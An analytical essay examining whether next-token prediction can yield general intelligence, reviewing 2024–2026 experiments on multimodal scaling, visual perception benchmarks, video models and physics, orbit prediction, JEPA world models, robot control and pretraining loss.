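Suppose text and vision each need 20 billion tokens at a billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model would then need about 50 trillion tokens of text and 2,500 trillion of images or video. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, the visual data would equal about ten years of YouTube uploads. The exponents for mixture-of-experts models are closer together, so by the same calculation the number of visual tokens needed per text token rises only about tenfold over a thousandfold increase in active parameters.

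These projections extend the trend to models far larger than any in the experiments, and the exponents don't look stable enough for that. In 2020 Henighan and colleagues estimated the exponent a at about 0.7 for every kind of data they tried, and later work on text lowered the estimate to around 0.5. For mixture-of-experts models, the table's values of a for the loss on text range from 0.36 to 0.65. Khandelwal and colleagues, using discrete image tokens, found that vision needs parameters and data in balance, much as text does. The greater need for data that Tong and colleagues found for vision may partly reflect how they represented images and measured the loss.

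Repeating data is not much of a way out. Khandelwal and colleagues model the value of showing a model the same data r times, relative to showing it once, as

φ(r) = 1 + R(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R))

where R depends on the modality. If R were 1, two passes would be worth 1.63 times as much as one and five passes 1.98 times, and no number of passes would be worth more than 2. In their experiments, going over image or audio data more than twice brought almost no benefit, and 5 billion tokens seen five times were worth less than about 15 billion different tokens seen once. Text tolerates more repetition. They didn't test records of movement or touch, but if those behave like images, a developer can't make up for a small collection by reusing it.

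### Introducing vision late

Many multimodal systems, such as Emu3.5, start from a finished text model. The Meta and Oxford group tested the effect of this by training models on a trillion tokens each, introducing images after zero to 800 billion tokens of plain text. The later the images came, the worse the model did on nearly every visual task, and extending the text phase beyond 600 billion tokens hardly improved its language.

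That comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, because the late starters also saw fewer images. The model that waited longest had 100 billion visual tokens, and the one that started immediately had 500 billion. A larger test gave two models the same number of visual tokens. Both were mixture-of-experts models with 13.5 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens each. One received visual tokens only in the last 40% of training, and the other started earlier. The early starter scored 52.9% on language tests, compared with 51.8% for the late starter, and 41.4% on questions about pictures, compared with 40.7%. Starting early therefore seems to help by about one percentage point on these tests, though the late starter was very slightly ahead on GenEval.

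The researchers also looked inside models that had received the same amount of mixed training after text phases of different lengths. All the models' image-processing layers started from random values. After a longer text phase, those layers produced weaker signals, and the model attended less to the picture it was describing. The researchers call this "vision laziness". Such a model might describe a green banana as yellow because bananas in text are usually yellow.

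Adding images and audio after a model has been trained on text can also damage its language ability. When Khandelwal and colleagues continued training a finished text model on 10 billion tokens of text and 20 billion each of images and audio, its loss on text jumped and didn't settle. A mixture with 40 billion tokens of text avoided the problem. So a commercial system may misread a picture because of the order in which its developers trained it, rather than because images were turned into tokens.

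### What the experiments mean for each side

Adding pictures did not improve the general text scores of Wu and colleagues' models, as it should have if text left out something that reasoning in general depends on. The difference in text loss also did not appear to grow over a 40-fold range of model sizes. These results weaken LeCun's argument that text is too poor a source, at least for abilities people can exercise on paper. They equally weaken the hope that video will make language models more intelligent across the board. The gains are mostly in seeing, navigating and keeping track of where things are, so they matter a lot if AGI includes physical skill but rather little if it means solving written problems.

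Tong and colleagues, including LeCun, trained a model that predicts the next frame as features from SigLIP 2, a vision encoder trained on captioned images, rather than as pixels. Features from the encoder's deepest layer support object recognition with 86% accuracy but have lost much of the fine detail. They worked better than encodings that preserve more detail, for answering questions and for generating pictures. This supports LeCun's preference for predicting summaries. It also shows that a transformer can learn to predict them while being trained on next-token prediction. The features can't collapse because the encoder is fixed. However, the system isn't trained entirely from scratch, since it relies on what the encoder learned from captioned images.

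All the models are small by current standards. The largest in the recent studies has 51 billion parameters and uses only 1.5 billion of them for each token, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion in total. Size may matter here, because the 2023 speech and text experiment suggests that some benefits appear only above a certain size. The visual data are nearly all still images or slow video. Tong and colleagues included about 12 million clips with written descriptions of physical actions, but they tested planning only on a robot's movement through its surroundings. None of the models went through reinforcement learning, so the experiments can't show whether a model trained on a lot of video learns faster from its own attempts. Evidence that it does would probably do more than any other result to persuade Sutton.

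## Tests of perception and physical understanding

The big commercial models of 2026 have trained on far more pictures than the models in those experiments, yet they still make mistakes about pictures that most people wouldn't make. The tokeniser may have discarded the detail that the question is about, the training data may have contained too few relevant examples or too narrow a range of them, or the training objective may have rewarded something other than working out what was going on. Since any of these could be the cause, a mistake doesn't by itself show that tokens can't convey the physical world. Engineers can improve a tokeniser and collect more data, so of these three causes, only a faulty objective would support the prediction claim, that no model which only predicts tokens will become AGI.

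### Easy questions about pictures

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. In one, the model must say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. About 58% of the questions include an image. The questions form 136 families of four, in which the task stays the same but details such as names or layout change. The researchers, who work at Google, kept only questions that at least one of a panel of slightly older models had got wrong, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail at everyday questions.

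The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. With five right answers out of six, this is 5/15, or a third. A family's score is the product of the values for its four questions, so one wrong answer among 24 is enough to cut it from 100% to 33%. By this harsh measure the top five models average 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 92.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, fast models, comes last with 18.6%.

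People make mistakes on these questions too. Four people tried the first question in each family without tools, and Kelly and colleagues dropped the family if fewer than three solved it. On the remaining questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, slightly below the single-try score of each of the 12 best models. The researchers didn't measure how consistent people are. If human errors were independent, a person would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶), though real errors probably aren't independent. So the exam results aren't enough to conclude that the best models are less reliable than people overall.

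People and the models failed at different things. In the human trials, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and algorithms, and the models' order was the reverse. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and most were miscounts or misjudged positions, directions and paths. The table gives the consistency score for some of the models.

| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision |
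|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, little reasoning | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, much reasoning | 97.5% | 69.9% |

Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42 points on mathematics but by only 3 on vision. This could be because the tokeniser discarded visual detail, which longer reasoning cannot recover, or because the model never learned to use detail that was in the tokens.

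The pattern of errors doesn't show whether the vision encoders lost the detail that the models needed. On average, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. A model that lacks the necessary detail can be right only by luck, so the occasional right answers suggest that some of the information survived. Luck could still explain them, though, because 40% of the failures were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. Models from different companies also tended to fail the same version of a question. In one family of four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one and rarely failed the other three. The companies presumably use different vision encoders, so a quirk of one encoder is an unlikely cause, but several encoders could lose the same kind of small detail.

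The table also shows that scores are rising quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 scores twice as high on vision as Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra is 16 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The remaining errors are therefore not good evidence of a permanent limit on models that read images as tokens.

Some visual tasks require more than one look. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) made 85 realistic images for tasks such as following a rope through a tangle or counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial view. A program generated the shapes and routes at random, so a short description can't capture them. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 10.6% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs scored 24.7% to 50.6%.

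Those programs read the original pixels, so their advantage may mean the tokens leave something out. But a program can follow a rope step by step without losing its place, which would help even if the tokens left nothing out. Zhang and colleagues published the test in July, before GPT-6, and newer models have probably narrowed the gap.

Models' perception remains uneven in tests from the autumn. *HumanSightBench* (2026) covers 21 visual abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them, but the best scores on recognising text and on visual reasoning were only 45.3% and 50.0%. Eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra all failed the same 16% of the 2,876 questions in each of three runs. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models. It attributes 53% to perception, 41% to inferring things that the picture doesn't show directly, and only 5% to abstract reasoning.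 If those labels are right, far more of these failures came from missing or wrong information about the picture than from faulty logic.

### Video generators and physical laws

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks that learn to continue videos also learn physics. It used simulated balls, so the researchers knew exactly what should happen. The scenes showed a ball moving at a steady speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. The researchers trained diffusion models of 22 to 310 million parameters from scratch on between 30,000 and 3 million videos. Each model received the first three of 32 frames and generated the rest. The researchers measured the average error in the balls' velocity.

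For speeds and sizes within the training range, the largest model's error on steady motion was 0.012. This is close to perfect, since the true videos give an error of 0.010 when measured the same way. Outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427. More training data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range, which for a medium-sized model was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

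The models seemed to imitate the nearest training example rather than apply a rule. A model trained on videos of fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball reverse direction for no reason. If the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares, a model could turn a red square into a ball. Kang and colleagues found that colour had the most influence on which example a model imitated, followed by size, velocity and shape.

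The researchers ruled out the tokeniser as the cause by checking that it encoded and decoded these videos accurately. The range of the data mattered more than the amount. In a second experiment, each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. When a model trained on 6 combinations generated videos of unfamiliar ones, 67% looked physically wrong. The figure fell to 10% for a model trained on 60 combinations, with ten times as many videos.

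The training objective could still explain the failure on unfamiliar speeds, but the experiment can't confirm this because every model had the same objective. The test is also demanding, since training only on slow balls gives a network no particular basis for applying the same rule to fast ones. The models are tiny by current standards, and repeating the experiment on a commercial video generator would be difficult because outsiders don't know what its training videos contain.

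Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, used real experiments instead. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, consists of 66 experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets. They ran each one twice and filmed it from three angles each time. A model receives the opening of a video and generates the next five seconds. They found that the videos that looked realistic were not generally the physically accurate ones.

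Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, corrected 57.6% of the samples, some of which had misleading prompts or irrelevant movement in the recording. They score each generated video by

s = ¼ [min(1, r_MSE / v_MSE) + Σ min(1, v_k / r_k)]

The sum covers three measures of overlap with the real recording: where things move, where and when they move, and where and how much they move. MSE is the average squared difference between pixels. The label v marks a comparison of the generated video with the first real take, and r marks a comparison of the second real take with the first. Suppose the generated video's three overlaps are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.12, the second take's are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.40, and the generated video's MSE is four times the second take's. The score is ¼ (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.3) = 0.325, or 32.5 points out of 100. A model whose video matched the first take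 as closely as the second take does would score 100.

Six video generators scored between 25.3 and 34.8. The best was xAI's Grok Imagine Video, and OpenAI's Sora 2 got 26.5. These low scores don't come only from failures of physics. With the original prompts, Sora 2 got only 15.7, largely because it moved the camera when it should have kept it still. It had scored 40.6 with the same prompts in a single run in October 2025, close to its release, so the service apparently got worse. A video also loses points if it is physically possible but differs from what actually happened. And since the six systems differ in their compressors, data and training, the scores can't show what caused the errors.

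Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, three of whom had worked on Physics-IQ, published more encouraging results in 2025. They reported that Google's video generator Veo 3 could do visual tasks for which nobody had specifically trained it, such as marking the edges of objects and solving simple mazes. The user supplies a picture and an instruction, and the model generates a video of the solution. This resembles the way LLMs pick up new tasks from a prompt. A model could do such tasks and still score low on Physics-IQ, which requires the right movement in the right place at the right moment, because any valid route solves a maze.

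### Planets and Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer trained on orbits learns Newton's law or only how to predict orbits.

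They simulated 10 million solar systems and turned the planets' positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the next token. When the model predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

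To find out whether the model had learned Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. The law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A model that already relied on the law should need few examples, but the forces it predicted were badly wrong. When the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit its answers, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a baseline, they gave the true masses and positions to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar known cases. The same search, run on that method's answers, recovered Newton's law all five times.

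Vafa and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly filled in the missing values poorly. All three are now well over a year old, and a current model that can run code might well recognise the pattern, so this is probably the most outdated part of the result.

The orbit model predicted almost perfectly and still missed the law, but Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of that failure to the tokeniser. The result may therefore support the prediction claim less strongly than it appears to. A transformer starts with an unrelated random vector for each token, so bin 4,000 is no closer to bin 4,001 than to bin 12, and it has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. Vafa and colleagues' model had learned this only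 roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't work out r, let alone 1/r².

Liu and colleagues measured the problem on a simpler task, a point that swings back and forth. They looked for a direction in the network's vectors that matched the true positions of the bins, and scored the match by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. For V bins and D training tokens they found

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

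With 10,000 training tokens, this gives an R² of 0.99 for 128 bins and 0.87 for 1,024. Vafa and colleagues' model, which used 7,000 bins, had an R² of 0.86 despite training on 20 billion tokens. Using fewer bins helped much more than adding data, which helped less as the dataset grew. But fewer bins make each position less precise, so the designer has to compromise.

The other solution is to drop the bins and have the network read and predict the coordinates as real numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors built up as the model fed its predictions back in, until the planet fell into its sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to correct its own errors. The continuous version then outperformed the tokenised one at every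 dataset size they tried.

Even so, the continuous model learned a Keplerian description of the orbit. When it received the last 100 positions, its internal numbers encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues limited it to the last two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less precisely. Two positions are enough in principle, because under Newton's law a planet's present position and velocity determine where it goes next.

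Giving the model more positions made its predictions more accurate. A developer who cared only about prediction error would choose the model that fits ellipses, which suggests that the objective is partly responsible. But every orbit in both studies is an ellipse, so fitting ellipses was enough to predict the data. It might not be enough for recordings of spacecraft firing their engines, since an engine burn changes the ellipse. The two tests also measure different things. Liu and colleagues showed that the force could be read from inside the network, but a network can contain information without using it on new tasks, as Vafa and colleagues had warned.

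### Models that predict summaries of video

LeCun would explain results like these by saying that the models predict the wrong thing. His JEPAs predict summaries instead of pixels, and Meta has tested them on intuitive physics, the everyday expectations that babies develop in their first months.

Psychologists test babies by staging an impossible event, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and timing how long they stare. In 2025 Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues adapted this test for networks, using pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. They counted a network as right if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%. Meta's V-JEPA scored clearly above chance on properties such as objects continuing to exist when hidden. Models that predict pixels, and multimodal LLMs that answered in words, came closer to chance. V-JEPA stayed above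 chance even after training on just one week of distinct video, so a shortage of video seems unlikely to explain the other models' failure.

This is the most direct evidence for LeCun's side, but the models differed in training data and design as well as in objective. The pixel predictors filled in masked patches rather than predicting tokens in order, so the result doesn't directly apply to a model like Emu3. Prediction error may also be a poor measure of what a pixel predictor has learned, because changes in texture and lighting can affect it more than whether a toy is present. The LLMs predate the large gains in perception made in 2026. When Meta released a harder version of one of the video tests later in 2025, most models scored about 50%, while people were nearly perfect.

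V-JEPA 2, the successor, has 1.2 billion parameters. According to the abstract that Language Log reprints, it got 77.3% on Something-Something v2, a test of recognising hand movements. When predicting a cook's next action in kitchen videos, it had the right answer among its first five guesses 39.7% of the time, more often than earlier systems built for the task. With an LLM attached, it scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. This was the best result at the time for systems of about 8 billion parameters.

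For the robot tests, Meta added a predictor that takes actions into account and used LeCun's planning procedure, with a picture of the finished state as the goal. Meta reported that robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, though the tasks were simple. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) points out that the procedure does not explicitly enforce the laws of physics.

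Work from 2026 mostly builds on V-JEPA 2 rather than replacing it. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the V-JEPA encoder fixed and trains the action predictor on a much larger mixture of robot demonstrations. The paper reports that its method isn't directly comparable with the original because the data differ so much. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) also starts from the frozen encoder, but learns to predict the future and produce actions jointly. It describes two other new systems that combine JEPA-style prediction with a vision-language model. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites a study that attributes JEPA's success at planning to the combination of predicting summaries rather than pixels and taking actions into account. The survey also mentions a JEPA that represents uncertainty about the future but has so far worked only in theory and on toy problems.

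The most interesting hybrid comes from BAAI, the laboratory that titled its Emu3 paper "Next-Token Prediction is All You Need". Less than two years later, its *Orca* (2026) proposes "Next-State-Prediction" instead. Orca starts from a finished vision-language model and has the loss

L = λ_obs L_obs + λ_evt L_evt + λ_vqa L_vqa

where the λs are weights. L_obs is the error in predicting a summary of the next video frame. L_evt is the error in predicting a summary of a frame from the next or previous event, given a description of that event in words. L_vqa is ordinary next-token loss on answers to questions about videos. A fixed vision encoder supplies the target summaries.

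The total loss fell as BAAI added data to models of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. BAAI then froze the model and trained small add-ons to produce images and robot movements, and reports that these beat specialised systems of similar size. It has used only about a tenth of the 125,000 hours of video it collected. Orca does not fully support either side of the debate. BAAI, a leading advocate of pure token prediction, no longer relies on it alone, but token prediction is still one of the three parts of the loss, and Orca started from a model trained that way.

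### Telling the causes apart

To identify why a model fails, researchers have to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. They can't do this with benchmarks of finished commercial models, such as Humanity's First Exam and Physics-IQ. The controlled experiments come closer to identifying why a model fails, though none covers all three causes properly.

| Experiment | Tokeniser | Data | Objective |
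|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, simulated balls | Encoded and decoded the videos accurately | A wider range helped; more of the same didn't | Same for every model |
| Liu and colleagues, orbits | Fewer bins, or none, helped a lot | More helped, with diminishing returns | Predicting real numbers worked better once the training included noise |
| Garrido and colleagues, impossible events | Differed between models | One week of video was enough to beat chance | Predicting summaries did best, but other things differed too |

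For still pictures, researchers could test whether the tokeniser is at fault by decoding an image from its tokens, showing the result to people and asking them the question that the model got wrong. If people can answer correctly, the tokens contain the answer and the error has another cause. This works for a model like Emu3, whose tokeniser comes with a decoder. Most commercial models only take images as input, so somebody would first have to train a decoder for their encoders.

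The case against the objective is the hardest to assess. Liu and colleagues' result is the best evidence for it, because the model with the better orbit predictions represented the force less precisely. But a JEPA trained on the same orbits would also be rewarded for whatever predicts best, and fitting ellipses would work just as well. So the result counts against learning from narrow data by any kind of prediction. Garrido and colleagues' result does favour predicting summaries over predicting pixels. Confirming it would require training a next-token model and a JEPA of the same size on the same video, then giving both the same test of impossible events.

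## What systems in use can and cannot do

Finished commercial systems seldom show why a model succeeds or fails, but their performance can still show whether some of the sceptics' predictions were right. Several of those predictions named a task or a date.

### Predictions with dates

In a podcast interview in January 2022, LeCun described an object sitting on a table. The object will obviously move if somebody pushes the table, but he thought no text stated this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even "GPT-5000". By the end of that year, the original ChatGPT, which had learned only from text, could answer such questions. Most of its training text dated from 2021 or earlier, so it probably didn't learn the answer from the interview.

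That May, Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five things AI would not be able to do in 2029: follow a film, follow a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description, and turn arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a program can check. Marcus would concede if AI managed three of them. With three years to go, the proof task looks close to done and the code and novel tasks look within reach, but the cooking task does not.

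LeCun also predicted in January 2025 that within five years nobody in their right mind would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system. That prediction has until 2030 to come true, but early signs are against it. In March 2025 he said that scaling up LLMs would not produce human-level AI within two years, and that the result would be a system with a gigantic memory, not one that could invent solutions to new problems. Whether he is right about human-level AI depends on the definition of AGI, but his claim about invention is hard to reconcile with what happened in mathematics.

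### A proof of 17 million lines

Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). That is about eight times the size of mathlib, which took hundreds of people most of a decade to write. Someone typing a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 16 years to produce that much code, so Claude must have written nearly all of it.

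LeCun's compounding-error formula is hard to reconcile with a proof this long. At ten tokens a line, the proof has 170 million tokens. Under the formula, Claude would have an even chance of getting them all right only if it averaged about one fatal error per 245 million tokens, and nobody thinks it is that reliable.

It doesn't have to be, because Lean rejects a step that doesn't follow and the model can try again. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a proof consists of 500,000 small lemmas and that the model has a 30% chance of proving each one on any given try. The chance of proving them all first time is effectively zero. With up to 100 tries for each, the chance that even one stays unproved is about

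500,000 × 0.7¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The model needs a little over three tries per lemma on average, so errors add time in proportion to the proof's length but don't make the proof wrong. Real lemmas differ in difficulty, and a model may fail at some of them however often it tries. Alpöge's guidance presumably mattered most for those.

The compounding-error argument is stronger where nothing checks the steps. 虎嗅网 also reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. If errors occur at a constant rate during a task, as LeCun's formula assumes, the error rate fell by nearly half in seven months (ln 0.23 / ln 0.46 ≈ 1.9). These systems still fail at more than half of such tasks, but the method does not set a fixed error rate.

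The proof also can't have come from memory, because no earlier proof existed. That counts against the idea that LLMs only retrieve. It is less clear how much of the proof Claude invented, because Alpöge guided it for months.

None of this refutes Silver and Sutton, because practising against a checker is close to what they recommended.

LLMs may succeed at coding and mathematics because attempts can be checked easily and reliably. The explanation LeCun gave in Seoul, that the sequences are predictable, hardly fits a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859. If checking is the reason, then what LLMs can learn to do well depends largely on what people can build a checker for. For physical tasks, the nearest equivalent is a simulator, which is a much less accurate check.

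### Cats and housework

In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning professor at New York University, where LeCun also teaches, said that AI had passed a common-sense notion of AGI for problems that people can solve on paper. LeCun answered with house cats, domestic robots and teenage drivers as examples of what machines still can't match or do. The two statements are compatible because none of LeCun's examples is a problem that people can solve on paper.

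LeCun's examples can also be tested, at least roughly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes at each of ten household and light industrial tasks, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

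OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, and every model walked the robot to its goal every time. On the other six tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and no model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

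This result is surprisingly good for models that most people use to write emails, but poor by the standard a domestic robot would have to meet. The models fail more on some tasks than on others. A sum on an abacus can be worked out on paper, which leaves the robot only a small movement to make. Laundry is harder because it is soft, changes shape when the robot grips it, and has no notation to describe it.

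How well a language model operates a robot depends heavily on the controls it is given. In July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested this for Anthropic with several robot bodies (*Claude plays robotics*). When models had to choose each movement of an arm's gripper, the best completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. No model could get a collapsed G1, a humanoid robot, to stand up. Models did much better when they gave high-level instructions to a separate network already trained to walk or to handle objects. Even then, an arm generally did worse with a language model supervising that network than with the network alone, although the best supervisors helped on tasks the network couldn't do by itself.

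The July tests also give a rough idea of how far the models are from matching a cat's movement. The strongest models wrote control programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. In tests where the robot could start on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to its feet. Balancing the robot by direct control would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced only one every few seconds, so Berman and colleagues had to pause the simulation while the models generated each command.

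However, Berman and colleagues report that a general chat model with no robotics training can, "on a good run", slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze, using tools it writes or downloads. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim to the Seoul audience that no robot can do a task without any training for it. On simple control problems, newer models were hardly better than older ones at the first attempt but improved much more over the next few. That improvement is the kind of adaptation LeCun says is missing, though Sutton wouldn't call it learning.

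The Chinese article *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from 新智元, describes the same unevenness in another simulated test. Four general models beat specialised robot systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised system at manipulation such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it failed, then lifted it properly once somebody told it to hold the handles. Its training text surely included the fact that pots have handles for holding, but the model didn't use that fact until it appeared in the instructions. This is close to what Spiegel predicted about concepts that one modality doesn't share with another.

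Progress has been very fast since the summer. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into an index. On the five benchmarks it has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 accounted for much of the recent gain, and LLMs now hold the top two places, ahead of every architecture designed for robots. Most tasks on real robots are still unsolved, and the robots are slow.

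Factories are easier for robots than homes because the parts and their positions vary less. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November. In a proof of concept, a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is much better than any result in the dishwasher test, but it is one narrow job, and if each part counts as an attempt, a robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift would get 40 wrong. Gemini Robotics is better evidence for the tokenisation reply than Astra's piano playing, because its developers trained a multimodal model on robot movements, whereas Astra worked as a coding agent.

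Touch has turned out to matter less than some roboticists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he thought robots would need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots, which have none, learned both tasks from cameras and demonstrations, and he concluded that he had "wildly underestimated" the approach. Cameras can apparently show a good deal about force indirectly, through how things bend and slip. Touch may still be necessary for other work, such as nursing.

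### Driverless cars

LeCun's third example is that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a Level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He is right about Level 5, but Level 4 cars, which need no driver within a chosen area, already carry passengers routinely. Waymo said early in 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By September 2025 its cars had covered 127 million miles without a driver, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have on the same roads.

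LeCun's comparison between a teenager and a self-driving car is about how fast each learns. The teenager isn't a better driver than the car, at least in Phoenix. A teenager who practices for fifty hours at 30 miles an hour drives 1,500 miles. Waymo's cars have driven about 85,000 times that distance without a driver, not counting simulation or the years of testing with a safety driver. But the teenager starts with sixteen years of experience of how things move and what other people are likely to do. LeCun would say this is his point, since a machine with a good world model would have that head start too.

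Driverless cars are weak evidence about LLMs, because Waymo built most of its system before LLMs could process images. EMMA, a research model from 2024, was the closest thing to a test of the reply that images and motion can be turned into tokens. Waymo trained a version of Gemini to take in camera images and write the car's future positions as ordinary text. EMMA planned routes about as well as the best specialised systems on public benchmarks. However, it could handle only a few frames at a time, did not use the laser and radar sensors that Waymo's cars rely on, and took a lot of computing power to run. Waymo has since described a combined design, in which a model derived from Gemini interprets rare situations and a separate encoder processes the sensor data.

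### Whether scaling produced the gains

The size claim would look much weaker if the achievements of 2026 came from size alone. Until recently, nobody outside the laboratories could say much about this. In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of OpenAI code that the models had not trained on (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He describes the industry's techniques as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

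Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He helped develop OpenAI's scaling laws of 2020, so he is hardly an opponent of scale, but he stresses that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. The table combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that puts many benchmarks on one scale, as given in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

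| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 comes closest to a test of scaling alone. OpenAI made the model much larger and its loss fell, but it still scored 12 points below o3.

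In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between the two came almost entirely from training after the prediction stage and from the move to models that reason at length.

A change of tokeniser could partly explain the flat stretch. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a file makes 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, or 900 in total. If a new tokeniser splits the same file into 950 longer tokens and the total loss stays at 900, the loss per token rises to about 0.95. A real improvement of about 5% would then show up as no change. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement problems explain the shape of the curve, and an error of this size wouldn't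 account for a 22-point gap between two models with the same loss.

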